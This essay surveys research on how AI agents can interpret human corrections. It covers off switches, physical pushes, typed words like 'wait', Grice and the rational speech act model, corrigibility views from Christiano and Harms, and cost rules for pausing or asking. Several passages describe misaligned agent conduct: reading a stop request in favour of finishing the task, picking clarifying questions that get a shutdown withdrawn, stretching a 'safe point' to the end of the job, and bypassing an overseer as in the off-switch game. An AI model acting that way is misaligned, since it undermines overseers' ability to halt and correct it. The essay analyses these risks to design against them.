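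P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a path through a room but not a button press. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large, she almost always chooses the best one. The robot then updates its belief in r by Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by its earlier belief and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

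To apply the formula to a new signal, a developer has to specify the options and what each would lead the robot to do.

| Signal | Options the robot assumes | What the choice suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or do nothing | Staying put from now on is better than the rest of the plan |
| Pushing its arm | Every push the person could have given | The path this push leads to is better than the others |
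| Picking one of two paths | The two paths | The chosen path is better |
| Punishing it | Reward or punish | The path the person expected is better than the one the robot took |

An overseer who switches off an agent is choosing between halting and the whole remaining plan, so the choice doesn't show which part of the plan was at fault. The overseer might stop a robot crossing a room because it was heading for the wrong door or because it was about to knock over a vase.

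The agent's inference also depends on the options it assumes. Suppose the overseer presses stop while the agent is deleting a file, and the agent considers two explanations equally likely. Either she wants no more deletions, or she wants to stop only this one. The invented numbers below represent how good each outcome would be for her.

| What she wants | Stop | Carry on | Skip this file and carry on |
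| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No more deletions | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| To keep only this file | 0 | −2 | +2 |

If β is 1 and the agent assumes she could only press stop or do nothing, the formula gives a 98% chance that she presses stop if she wants no more deletions and an 88% chance if she wants to keep only this file. Because she would probably press stop in either case, the press raises the probability that she wants no more deletions only from 50% to 53%.

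If she could also have told the agent to skip the file, someone who cared only about that file would probably have done that instead. The chance that she would press the key is then 94% if she wants no more deletions and 12% if she cares only about that file, which raises the probability that she wants no more deletions to 89%. The key press supports a much wider scope when she had an easy way to ask for a narrower one.

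Real products differ in this way. At a Copilot CLI permission dialog, Escape refuses only the one request, so an overseer who presses Ctrl+C instead may well object to more than that request. But this inference holds only if she knows what Escape does and has time to think about it. If she pressed Ctrl+C because it was the only key she remembered, 53% would be closer to the truth than 89%.

Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of feedback a meta-choice, and they studied it in a simulation. A robot had to cross a grid to reach a goal while avoiding lava, and a simulated person could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction crossed the lava, so the person's best option was to switch the robot off. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the best option was a correction,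 and the robot learned from the unused off switch that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, this robot then made better choices in new grids than a robot that considered only the feedback it received.

This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated person chose according to the same formula that the robot assumed. When the researchers had the simulated person pick between kinds of feedback at random, a robot that took the choice to be deliberate drew much worse conclusions. They suggest dropping that assumption for people who choose poorly, as Summer Yue probably did when she typed full phrases to OpenClaw.

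An agent can also misjudge what an option leads to. For example, some Claude Code users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves. In Jeon and colleagues' treatment of an off switch, the robot halts and nothing more happens, so an agent that followed it would conclude that these users preferred half-finished work to finished work, when they actually preferred to finish it themselves. The agent could draw the right conclusion only if it included that outcome among the possibilities it considered.

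### From one push to a lasting preference

The most direct tests of this kind of inference with people have used robot arms. An arm that works near people usually gives way when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path. If it is carrying a mug too high above a table, the person has to keep holding it down until the task ends. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot should learn from the push and carry the mug lower for the rest of the task.

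Their robot scores a path by its features, which are measurable aspects such as the cup's height, its tilt or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight that represents how much the person wants more or less of it. When someone pushes the arm, the robot goes through four steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and spreads the change smoothly over the rest of the movement. The result is its guess at the path the person wanted.
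2. It adds up each feature along the planned path and along the bent one.
3. It changes the weights according to the difference between the totals.
4. It plans the rest of the movement again with the new weights.

The rule for the third step is:

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ gives the feature totals of a path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. If a push lowers the height total from 30 to 20 and α is 0.05, the weight on height falls by 0.5, so the robot favours lower paths from then on.

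The arm gives way only while the person pushes, but the new weights apply to the rest of the task, which is one answer to the question of scope. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open whether the robot should carry the weights over to the next task. A push may show that a person wants this mug lower today without showing how they want a plate carried tomorrow.

Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, took part in a test of the method. Their tasks were to get the robot arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Each person tried every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that returned to its original path after a push. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and its paths were closer to the intended ones. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood what they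 wanted, the learning robot averaged 5.1 and the other averaged 1.7.

Participants didn't find the learning robot any more predictable, however. One said that it seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push. An overseer needs to know what an agent learned from her correction to tell whether it learned the wrong thing.

The experiment left out much of what makes corrections hard to interpret. The researchers chose the goal of each task and showed participants the desired path beforehand. The robot also had only two features to consider, speed and the one that needed correcting, so it was unlikely to attribute a correction to the wrong one.

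### When one push changes several features

A real push usually changes more than the person intends. Someone who presses the arm down to lower the cup may also move it closer to the laptop. Suppose the push lowers the height total by 10, as before, and reduces the total for distance from the laptop by 4. The rule lowers the weights on height and distance by 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. The robot correctly infers that she wants the cup lower, but it also infers that she wants it closer to the laptop, which she may very much not want.

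*Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a remedy that Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues at Rice University proposed that year. For each push, the robot works out which single feature the person is most likely trying to change and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it would change the weight on height and leave the weight on distance alone. In a user study, people got better results teaching one feature at a time than when the robot updated every weight at once, especially when a task required changes to several features.

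That last result holds even though someone who wants two changes has to push at least twice, because with the older rule each push could also disturb a weight that was already right, and the person would have to push again to restore it. Updating one feature at a time makes each correction narrower, so the person needs some extra pushes when the robot interprets her pushes correctly and fewer when it doesn't.

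*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a robot that considers a person's pushes together, rather than comparing each one only with what the robot was doing just before, because people can't correct everything in one push. For example, a small push to the left may make little sense alone but be easy to understand as a fix for a side effect of an earlier push downwards.

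The same problem arises in the shared folder. The file the agent was deleting when the overseer typed "wait" might be a two-year-old PDF in the March folder, last edited by a colleague. An agent that learned from every feature at once would become reluctant to delete PDFs, old files, anything in the March folder and anything last edited by that colleague. An agent that learned from only one feature would stay closer to what she meant if it picked the right one, but with four plausible candidates and a single word to go on, it would often pick the wrong one.

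### Corrections that no known feature explains

Sometimes the person cares about something that isn't on the robot's list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Because the push also lowers the arm slightly, the robot learns to stay near the table. Picking a single feature doesn't help, because none of the robot's features represents what she cares about.

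Keeping track of uncertainty in the usual way doesn't help either. A Bayesian robot compares its candidate explanations with one another, so if they are all bad, it still shifts its belief towards the least bad one.

Bobu and colleagues' solution relies on people not wasting effort. If the person had wanted the arm nearer the table, she would have pushed it straight down. She pushed mostly sideways, with much more force than she needed to lower it by that amount, so she was probably trying to do something else. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in its features and compares it with the actual push:

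β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the actual push, ‖u\*‖ is the strength of the smallest sufficient one, and k is the number of ways the person can push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. β̂ estimates the β in Jeon and colleagues' formula, so it measures how sensible the correction looks given the features the robot knows about. For that arm, if a push of strength 5 would have been enough, β̂ is about 0.32 when the person pushes with strength 6 and about 0.02 when she pushes with strength 13.

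To find out which values of β̂ are normal, the researchers had 12 people make deliberate corrections to a robot arm carrying a cup. They then calculated β̂ with and without the corrected feature in the robot's model. It was close to zero without the feature and significantly higher with it. The robot can use these data to convert a new β̂ into a probability that the correction concerns a feature in its model. The lower that probability, the less it learns from the correction. It applies the full update if the probability is one and leaves its weights unchanged if it is zero.

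In a second experiment, 12 participants corrected a robot that either applied this test or learned fully from every push. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the test brought its behaviour significantly closer to the intended path. When the robot had the feature, the researchers found no significant difference, though a study this small could miss a modest drop in performance. With the test, participants also reported less unintended learning and less need to undo their own corrections.

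The test can't distinguish a push made for a reason the robot doesn't know from a push that is merely clumsy. Someone who wants the cup lower but is standing at an awkward angle may push inefficiently, and the robot will then learn too little from a correction it could have understood. The test also doesn't supply the missing feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), an extended version of the work, emphasizes that the method reduces unintended learning but doesn't teach the robot the behaviour the person wanted. Someone who wants the arm to stay away from her may have to push it away every time it comes near. A robot that detects that something is missing can at least ask her to demonstrate it.

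These studies involved few people, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and used robot arms with a short list of features written by the researchers. An agent built on a language model has no such list and can think of far more reasons for a correction. It is therefore less likely to lack the right explanation, but it has more wrong ones to choose from. Typed corrections also have no obvious equivalent of the force of a push, because typing "wait" takes the same effort whatever the reason.

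One feature of Bobu and colleagues' design does carry over to software agents. The robot's arm gives way to a person's push whether or not the robot can explain the push, and the test affects only how much the robot learns. A software agent could likewise halt as soon as it received an unexplained "wait", and change its beliefs about other files only as far as it understood the reason. This would also remove the most worrying implication of the off-switch game, because the agent's opinion of the overseer's judgement would affect what it learned from her instruction but not whether it obeyed.

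A person can also explain a push in words. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues built QuickLAP, a system that combines physical corrections with speech, because a push shows exactly where the person wants the arm to go but often not why. A language model infers from the person's words which features matter, and the robot uses this to interpret the push. If someone moves the arm sideways and says "careful, the laptop", the robot has much less reason to conclude that they wanted the cup closer to the table.

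## Reading a correction as a message

An overseer types "wait" because she expects the agent to work out what she wants, and she might choose different words for an agent that had misunderstood her a minute earlier. A physical push is different because it moves a robot's arm directly, even if the robot doesn't know that a person pushed it.

On a third view, the agent should therefore ask what the person meant by her words in that situation. It still has to consider which goals would make her behaviour sensible, as a robot does when someone pushes its arm, but it also has to consider what she expected it to understand and why she said this rather than something else.

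### How listeners get from words to intentions

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning in *Meaning* (1957). Spots can mean measles without anyone intending anything by them. When a person means something by a remark, she intends it to affect her listener partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. An overseer means something in this second way when she types "wait". Her slow typing may be a sign that she is tired, but she doesn't mean anything by it.

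In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice explained how people can mean more than their words state. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect her to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as they need. If a remark seems to fall short of these expectations, they look for something she could have meant that would make it reasonable.

Suppose the agent is deleting files from the March folder and the overseer types "Dana is still using March". The overseer has only stated a fact, but it would be irrelevant unless they wanted the agent to leave those files alone. The agent should therefore treat the message as a request to do so, even though no list of stop phrases would include it.

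In less obvious cases, the agent should use probabilities. Suppose it is deleting a file when the overseer types "wait", and it considers three things she may want. It first gives each a probability based on the job so far, then estimates how likely she would be to say "wait" if she wanted it. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the two probabilities for each possibility and dividing each product by the sum of all three products, 0.37.

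| What she may want | Probability before the message | Chance she would say "wait" | Product | Probability after the message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop everything | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Stop this step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Explain yourself | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

After the message, the probability that she wants to stop only this step rises from 0.5 to 0.68. If the agent had just announced a plan that made no sense, "explain yourself" would start with a higher probability, and the same word might support a different reading.

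So far this is the same calculation that robots use to learn from a push. The theory of meaning helps with the third column, the chance that she would say "wait". In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a way to calculate it that now goes by the name of the rational speech act model. It has three steps:

1. Imagine a literal listener, who knows only which meanings each phrase allows and divides belief evenly among them.
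2. Imagine a speaker who chooses her phrase according to how well that listener would understand it.
3. Apply Bayes' rule to what that speaker says.

In its simplest form, the second step is:

P(phrase | meaning) ∝ L(meaning | phrase) × exp(−cost)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", L is the probability the literal listener gives the speaker's meaning after hearing the phrase, and the cost is the effort of producing the phrase.

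Suppose the overseer could say "wait", "stop everything" or "explain what you're doing". "Wait" fits all three meanings, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one third. Each longer phrase fits only one meaning. If effort doesn't matter, an overseer who wants everything to stop is three times as likely to say "stop everything" as "wait", so she says "wait" with probability 0.25. The probability is the same if she wants an explanation. If she wants to stop only this step, "wait" is the only phrase that fits, so she is certain to say it. With the same starting probabilities as before, hearing "wait" raises the probability of "stop this step" to 0.80 and lowers "stop everything" to 0.08 and "explain yourself" to 0.12.

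Most of that rise comes from the longer phrases she could have typed but didn't. But an alarmed person may type the shortest word available. If the extra effort makes each longer phrase a third as attractive, the probability that she wants to stop only this step falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

### What "that" refers to

"Do not do that", which Summer Yue typed to OpenClaw, leaves the agent to work out what "that" is. Suppose the agent in the shared folder has renamed some reports, is deleting the third of five old drafts, and has announced that it will empty the archive next. The overseer could be objecting to any of these:

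- deleting this draft
- deleting all five drafts
- deleting anything in the folder
- deleting files without asking her first
- emptying the archive
- renaming the reports, which she has only just noticed

Grice's assumption that speakers say what is relevant helps a little. People normally say "do not" about something the listener can still avoid, so the renaming is an unlikely target. If she minded the renaming, she would more naturally write "change those back". The other five targets remain possible, and they differ greatly in scope.

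*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people settle such questions in conversation. A speaker says something, and the listener gives evidence of understanding it, perhaps by nodding, saying "OK" or doing the next relevant thing. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A rough understanding may be enough to rename a draft but not to delete one.

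By this standard, an agent that stops without saying anything has done only part of its job, because the overseer can't tell how it understood her correction. A reply such as "I've stopped deleting. Two drafts are gone and the archive is untouched" would show her, and she could easily correct the agent if she had meant something else.

Clark and Brennan also pointed out that the medium affects how hard this is. In face-to-face conversation, a reply usually comes right after the remark it answers, but in writing, other messages may come between them. An agent makes this harder if it keeps acting while the overseer types.

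Even when people give feedback by pressing a button, it can be unclear which action they mean. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People typically give feedback 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind, and in that time such a robot makes 6 to 24 more decisions. The researchers' software therefore applied each button press to what the robot had been doing six decisions earlier. Typing a sentence takes longer, and the time varies more, so a fixed delay would often match a typed "that" to the wrong action.

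### What people mean by praise and punishment

People also choose signals other than words to make themselves understood. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path around a garden to a house. In the first experiment, each participant saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

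A dog could take a treat as something to collect or as a comment on its last step. Suppose the trainer gives a treat for each step towards the house and does little to punish steps back. A dog that only wants treats will walk back and forth along the path forever, but a dog that takes each treat to mean "that was right" will reach the house. Of the 39 participants in the analysis, 36 gave feedback that created at least one loop the dog could repeat for a net gain. On one six-step loop that ran partly through the garden, the average feedback added up to +1.20, with a treat counted as +1 and a shock as −1.

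Participants also kept this up when it didn't work. In later experiments, 540 people trained software learners. Some learners collected rewards, while others tried to infer what the trainer wanted. The reward collectors exploited the loops and were less likely to learn the whole route, but the researchers found no sign that people cut the rewards for these learners, whether the character on the screen was a dog or a child.

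The same praise could still mean different things from different people. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded steps in the right direction and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so their treats meant something like "you're allowed there" rather than "correct".

*Punishment*, a separate study of whether punishment works as an incentive or as communication, suggests the same thing. Its participants expected a punishment that communicated disapproval but left the offender no worse off to work as well as one that imposed a loss.

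These results count strongly against building an agent that treats its overseer's approval as a score to maximise. They count less against treating corrections as evidence, because Ho and colleagues' communicative learner also used Bayes' rule to infer what the trainer wanted. The results are limited by the fact that participants could give feedback only with a slider and knew that the learners weren't real.

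A correction can also reflect how an action compares with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that a virtual dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal without crossing forbidden cells, and showed it behaving that way for two rounds. In the third round, the dog took the same route in every condition, avoiding the forbidden cells but going further than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

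"No" may mean "you can do better than that" rather than "never do that". For example, an overseer might say "better" when the agent starts archiving old drafts instead of deleting them, then complain a week later that it isn't sorting them. Neither comment would be a standing rule about archiving.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method called COACH around this finding. It takes feedback to represent what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

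A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well things go if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is how well they go if it behaves as usual from s onward. Once the learner always takes a good action in s, that action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is zero. A trainer can then stop praising the action without implying that it has become wrong.

The researchers compared COACH on a wheeled robot with TAMER, an older method that treats feedback as a measure of how good an action is, regardless of what the learner usually does. After many rapid rewards had taught the TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, a single further reward for staying still made it drive forward, because this was less reward than before and lowered its estimate of how good staying still was. With COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour, so this doesn't happen. The robot learned each of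 five behaviours with COACH in under two minutes, but the trainer was a researcher who understood the method, so the trial doesn't show how well other people would do.

### Verbal corrections while a robot moves

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) presents LILAC, a system that lets people correct a robot arm in words while it is moving. LILAC shares control with the user, who steers with a joystick. The arm can move in six ways but the joystick has only two axes, so the software uses the latest instruction to decide what each axis does. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the arm through that task. If the book arrives at a slight angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the same stick then adjusts the tilt.

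The correction "to the left" means much the same wherever the objects are, but a robot can't follow "towards the blue marker" without knowing where the marker is. LILAC uses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to sort corrections by whether they depend on the surroundings. It can then learn a phrase such as "to the left" from a single example, instead of needing one for each arrangement of objects on the table.

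LILAC also has a rule for how long a correction lasts. A correction applies until the user gives another one or presses a button to show that the robot has dealt with it. Pressing the button restores the previous instruction. The overseer of the shared folder has no such button to tell the agent that her "wait" is over.

Twelve people used LILAC and two other systems, one that allowed no corrections and one in which the robot worked alone from the first instruction. They succeeded significantly more often with LILAC at grasping objects, moving them and completing whole tasks. However, some quickly abandoned the main instruction and did most of the task through small corrections, so the robot no longer contributed much.

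LILAC's failures show how much a short correction depends on its context. The system interprets each phrase without the ones before it, so it can't make sense of "no, the other way" or "undo that". An agent built on a recent language model can use the earlier conversation, so it should do better with such phrases. It could still misread "rotate" and "tilt", which people used sometimes from their own point of view and sometimes from the robot's. The earlier conversation resolves that only if it shows which point of view the speaker had in mind.

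### How well the agent has to know the overseer

In *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2017) argued that an agent needs only a rough understanding of a person to interpret the corrections that matter most. It doesn't need an accurate model of her preferences to predict that she wants it to turn off when she presses the off button, or that she doesn't want it to lie to her. An agent can therefore read the most important corrections as messages even when they come from a new user.

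Christiano describes an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to correct it. When she presses the button, the agent turns off because that is what she wants now. It doesn't have to work out whether turning off serves her long-term goals.

An agent that asks what its overseer wants at this moment could be badly wrong about her long-term goals and still stop. This would avoid the weakness of the off-switch game, in which a robot that is certain and wrong has a reason to bypass the human. Christiano sees a similar danger in any agent that accepts correction only as a means to goals it believes it shares with the overseer, because a small error about those goals could make the two adversaries.

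He expects this kind of prediction to improve as agents become more capable. But he acknowledges that an agent that has learned to predict what people want may fail in situations unlike its training, and that a learned disposition to accept correction does not adequately protect against this. His argument is strongest for an off button, which has one obvious meaning. An agent with a rough model of its overseer would know that "do not do that" is an objection, but might not know whether she objects to deleting one draft or all five.

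Max Harms, who also works on AI alignment, has a different account of what a corrigible agent should aim for. In his view it should treat itself as a tool that may have flaws and concentrate on keeping the person it answers to able to find and fix them. Satisfying that person's preferences is not its main purpose. He illustrates the idea with stories about an agent called Cora and her overseer, Prince, several of which turn on unclear instructions:

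| What Prince says | What is unclear | What Cora does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw pictures of cats | How many | Draws for hours, realises he may have wanted only a few, and checks with him |
| Make the house look nice | What he would count as nice | Asks what he means, then starts with changes he can reverse |
| Shut down, while she is painting his car | Whether to leave the wet paint | Starts to put the brushes away while asking whether to stop at once |
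| Buy bread | Whether he needs it gluten-free, as she overhears in the shop | Buys ordinary bread, because the shop accepts returns |

The bread case shows where Harms disagrees with anyone who wants the agent to act on its best guess about what a person would like. Cora has good evidence that Prince would prefer a different loaf, but she follows the instruction in its ordinary sense because this makes her easy to predict and he can easily correct the mistake. In the shared folder case, an agent like Cora would prefer a reading of "wait" that the overseer could reverse, even if another reading seemed slightly more likely.

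In the paint story, Cora keeps working for a moment after Prince tells her to shut down. This is a concern because an agent that put its files in order before stopping could delete several more of them. In another of Harms's stories, Prince orders a shutdown when no job is unfinished, and Cora obeys at once. An agent would need to recognise which kind of case it was in. Harms offers the stories as descriptions of what people should want rather than as a method for building it, and he accepts that some cases have no clear answer. He does expect thoughtful people to agree on what Cora should do in simple cases, which researchers could test by asking them.

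### Can the agent choose the reading that suits it?

An agent that is allowed to interpret corrections can interpret them in favour of its task, even without being dishonest. Suppose developers trained it mainly to finish jobs, and it has come to expect that users who interrupt usually want an explanation. It might then start with probabilities of 0.1 for "stop everything", 0.2 for "stop this step" and 0.7 for "explain yourself". Using the first table's chances of a user saying "wait" in each case, it would correctly update these to 0.11, 0.37 and 0.52. It would then post an explanation and continue deleting files.

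Harms describes a subtler version of the problem. An agent told to shut down may have several reasonable ways to check that it has understood, and some may be more likely than others to make the person withdraw the order. An agent that would rather keep running could choose one of these without saying anything false.

Christiano would have the agent consider how happy the overseer would be with the action it is about to take. If it favours a reading because that reading defeats her attempt to correct it, he thinks it should easily predict that she would object. Harms would have the agent distrust its own reluctance to comply. In Harms's example, when Prince orders the shutdown, Cora gives little weight to her reasons for continuing because a flaw in her reasoning might have produced them. Both approaches depend on the agent's judgement, and the training that distorted its reading of "wait"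 could also have distorted its prediction of what the overseer would mind.

Supporters of fixed commands have a stronger reply, which is that the software could pause the deletions before the agent interprets anything. A pause fits all three readings of "wait", and an overseer who only wanted an explanation would lose only a few seconds. The agent's interpretation would still affect what happens after the pause. For example, the agent could decide that the overseer cared only about the third draft and go on to delete the last two.

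### When the overseer isn't choosing her words carefully

The other main objection is that people don't always choose their signals to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. They call a person literal if she simply pursues her goal and pedagogic if she acts to teach the robot what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes she is. "Literal" here doesn't mean taking words at face value.

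In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, raises the probability that grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain of it. If she was only walking home, the pedagogic robot has inferred far too much from her choice.

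Milli and Dragan proved that one of these mistakes is safer than the other. Whatever the task, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, although neighbours may tie:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof ranks the four pairs in three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so this pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. That second pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot, because teaching the literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth, a literal person with a pedagogic robot. The robot wrongly assumes a literal person in the second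 pair and a teacher in the fourth.

They then tested both robots on data that Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had collected for *Showing versus doing*. Sixty people had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each of which could be safe or dangerous. Some were only earning points, while others knew that a learner would study their route. The robots had to infer from each route which colours were safe. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with the people who were teaching, although in theory the pedagogic robot should have done better with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

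Part of the reason seems to be that people who are trying to teach don't always teach the way the model expects. The pedagogic model better described only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in the simulation, so this explains only some of the result. Giving the pedagogic robot a more realistic model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour didn't help.

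The objection applies to the rational speech act calculation, which reached 0.80 by assuming that the overseer would have used a clearer phrase if one had fitted. If she types "wait" whenever anything alarms her, the word doesn't favour any of the three meanings, so the probabilities should stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An agent that assumed careful wording would be much too confident that she wanted to stop only one step, and it might resume the deletions when she wanted everything to stop.

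Supporters of the message view can reply that Milli and Dragan studied routes through a grid. Someone may walk along a pavement without thinking about who is watching, but hardly anyone types "not the March folder" to an agent without wanting it to understand. This reply holds for what the overseer wrote, but less well for conclusions drawn from what she left out, especially when she is in a hurry. An agent can take "not the March folder" as a firm instruction about March without concluding that she has checked the April folder and is happy for it to go.

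## Pausing to ask when the signal is unclear

A fourth view is that an agent that receives an unclear signal should pause the action in doubt, list the interpretations it can't choose between and let the overseer pick one. For example, an overseer who types "not the March folder" may never have thought about April, and the agent can find out by asking her.

The argument for asking is that a wrong guess can do more harm than a question. Suppose an agent is deleting drafts and its overseer says "wait", which could mean "keep this draft" or "stop deleting drafts". If the agent wrongly assumes the first, it will delete two more drafts that she may not be able to recover, whereas answering a question takes her a few seconds. Asking is less useful when both readings allow the same next step. If she might mean either "don't delete it" or "put it in the archive", the agent can archive the draft and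 satisfy both.

*ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a set of design principles from Meta, goes further. It says an agent should clarify and confirm the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, that covers almost every step, because an agent is rarely sure of every detail, such as what the user would like a renamed file to be called. *ADEPTS* also says agents should learn users' preferences, partly so that they need to ask less. But even an agent that knows its user well needs some way to decide which doubts are worth asking about.

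### The cost of continuing, halting and asking

Let p be the probability that the overseer wants an action halted. The agent has three choices:

- **Continue.** The expected cost is p × M, where M is the loss from a missed stop.
- **Halt** until she gives a new instruction. The expected cost is (1 − p) × F, where F is the loss from a false stop.
- **Pause and ask.** The cost is c, which covers her attention and a short delay.

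The third loss applies only if she answers promptly and correctly. Continuing is then better than asking when p is below c/M, and halting is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/F. The agent should ask when p is between those two thresholds.

In this illustration, a missed stop does 100 units of harm, a false stop 5 and a question 1. The agent should then continue if the probability that its overseer wants it to stop is below 1%, ask if that probability is between 1% and 80%, and halt if it is above 80%.

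| Chance she wants a halt | Cost of continuing | Cost of halting | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 | Continue |
| 5% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 50% | 50.0 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 90.0 | 0.5 | 1 | Halt |

Now suppose the agent is only renaming files and keeps a list of the old names, so the penalty for a missed stop is 2 instead of 100. The agent should then continue while p is below 50%, ask between 50% and 80%, and halt above 80%. The upper threshold is unchanged because it depends only on the penalties for asking a question and for a false stop. The lower threshold is much higher, so an agent that asked as readily about renaming as about deleting would ask far too often.

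The rule can require different actions for different parts of one job. The earlier Bayes calculation gave a 68% chance that "wait" meant stopping only the current step and a 16% chance that it meant stopping everything. There is therefore an 84% chance that she wants the current deletion stopped, so the agent should abandon it without asking. The chance that she also wants the remaining deletions stopped is 16%, well within the range where the agent should ask. It could write, "I've kept this draft. Should I still delete the other two?"

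It makes sense for an agent to pause everything briefly before working out which parts need an answer. By the same reasoning as above, the agent would carry on renaming files, since 16% is below 50%, and an overseer who has just typed "wait" would probably find that alarming. But that calculation applies the full penalty for a false stop, 5, to any halt, and a ten-second pause does much less harm. If the penalty for a pause is 0.1, pausing the renaming is worthwhile once p passes about 5%.

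A more serious weakness is that p is the agent's own estimate. If the agent puts p at 0.5% when it is really 50%, the rule will lead it to keep deleting without asking. The agent should therefore obey a clear "stop" without doing the calculation, and the rule is best kept for signals that no fixed command covers.

### When the pause itself does harm

Pausing can sometimes harm the work. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database layout to a new one. If it stops halfway, some records will be in each layout, and the company's website may fail for every customer until someone finishes or reverses the move.

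Let h be the harm of halting at once. The company suffers this harm whether or not the overseer wanted a halt. The agent could instead carry on to the next safe point, such as the end of the current batch of records, and halt there. Let m be the damage the agent does on the way to that point if she did want a halt. The costs are:

- halting at once: h + (1 − p) × F
- halting at the next safe point: p × m + (1 − p) × F

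A false stop does the same harm in both cases, so halting at once is better only when p × m is greater than h. If h is 30 and m is 10, the agent should go on to the safe point even when it is certain that she wants a halt. If the rest of the batch would overwrite records that nobody has backed up, m might be 100, and with h still at 30 the agent should halt at once when p is above 30%.

The same harm affects the choice between continuing and asking. In the table, M stays at 100 and c stays at 1, while h is 30 and m is 10.

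| Chance she wants a halt | Continue to the end | Pause at once and ask | Pause at the next safe point and ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 31 | 3 |
| 50% | 50 | 31 | 6 |

If the agent can only pause immediately, it should ask only once p reaches 31%. If it can wait for a nearby safe point to pause, asking is worthwhile from about 1.1%. It can also send the question immediately and finish the batch while she reads it, so she may have answered by the time it reaches the safe point.

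Developers can make safe points more frequent. Many databases let a program group its changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves the data unchanged. If each batch is one transaction, an immediate halt loses a little work but doesn't leave a batch half done. OpenAI (2025) asks for similar preparation in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Before taking an irreversible action, a model should try to limit the damage an abrupt shutdown would do, including one that follows a stop request. OpenAI's suggestions include backing up data, doing a trial run, and recording what the model has done and how to reverse it. A backup also lowers M, because it makes a missed stop easier to repair.

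An agent that may continue to the next safe point before pausing could treat the end of the job as that point so that it can finish its task. Developers can guard against this by marking the safe points before the work starts and limiting how long the agent may take to reach one. The overseer should also be able to stop the agent immediately, even between safe points, since she may know that the batch itself is the problem.

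### When the overseer is away

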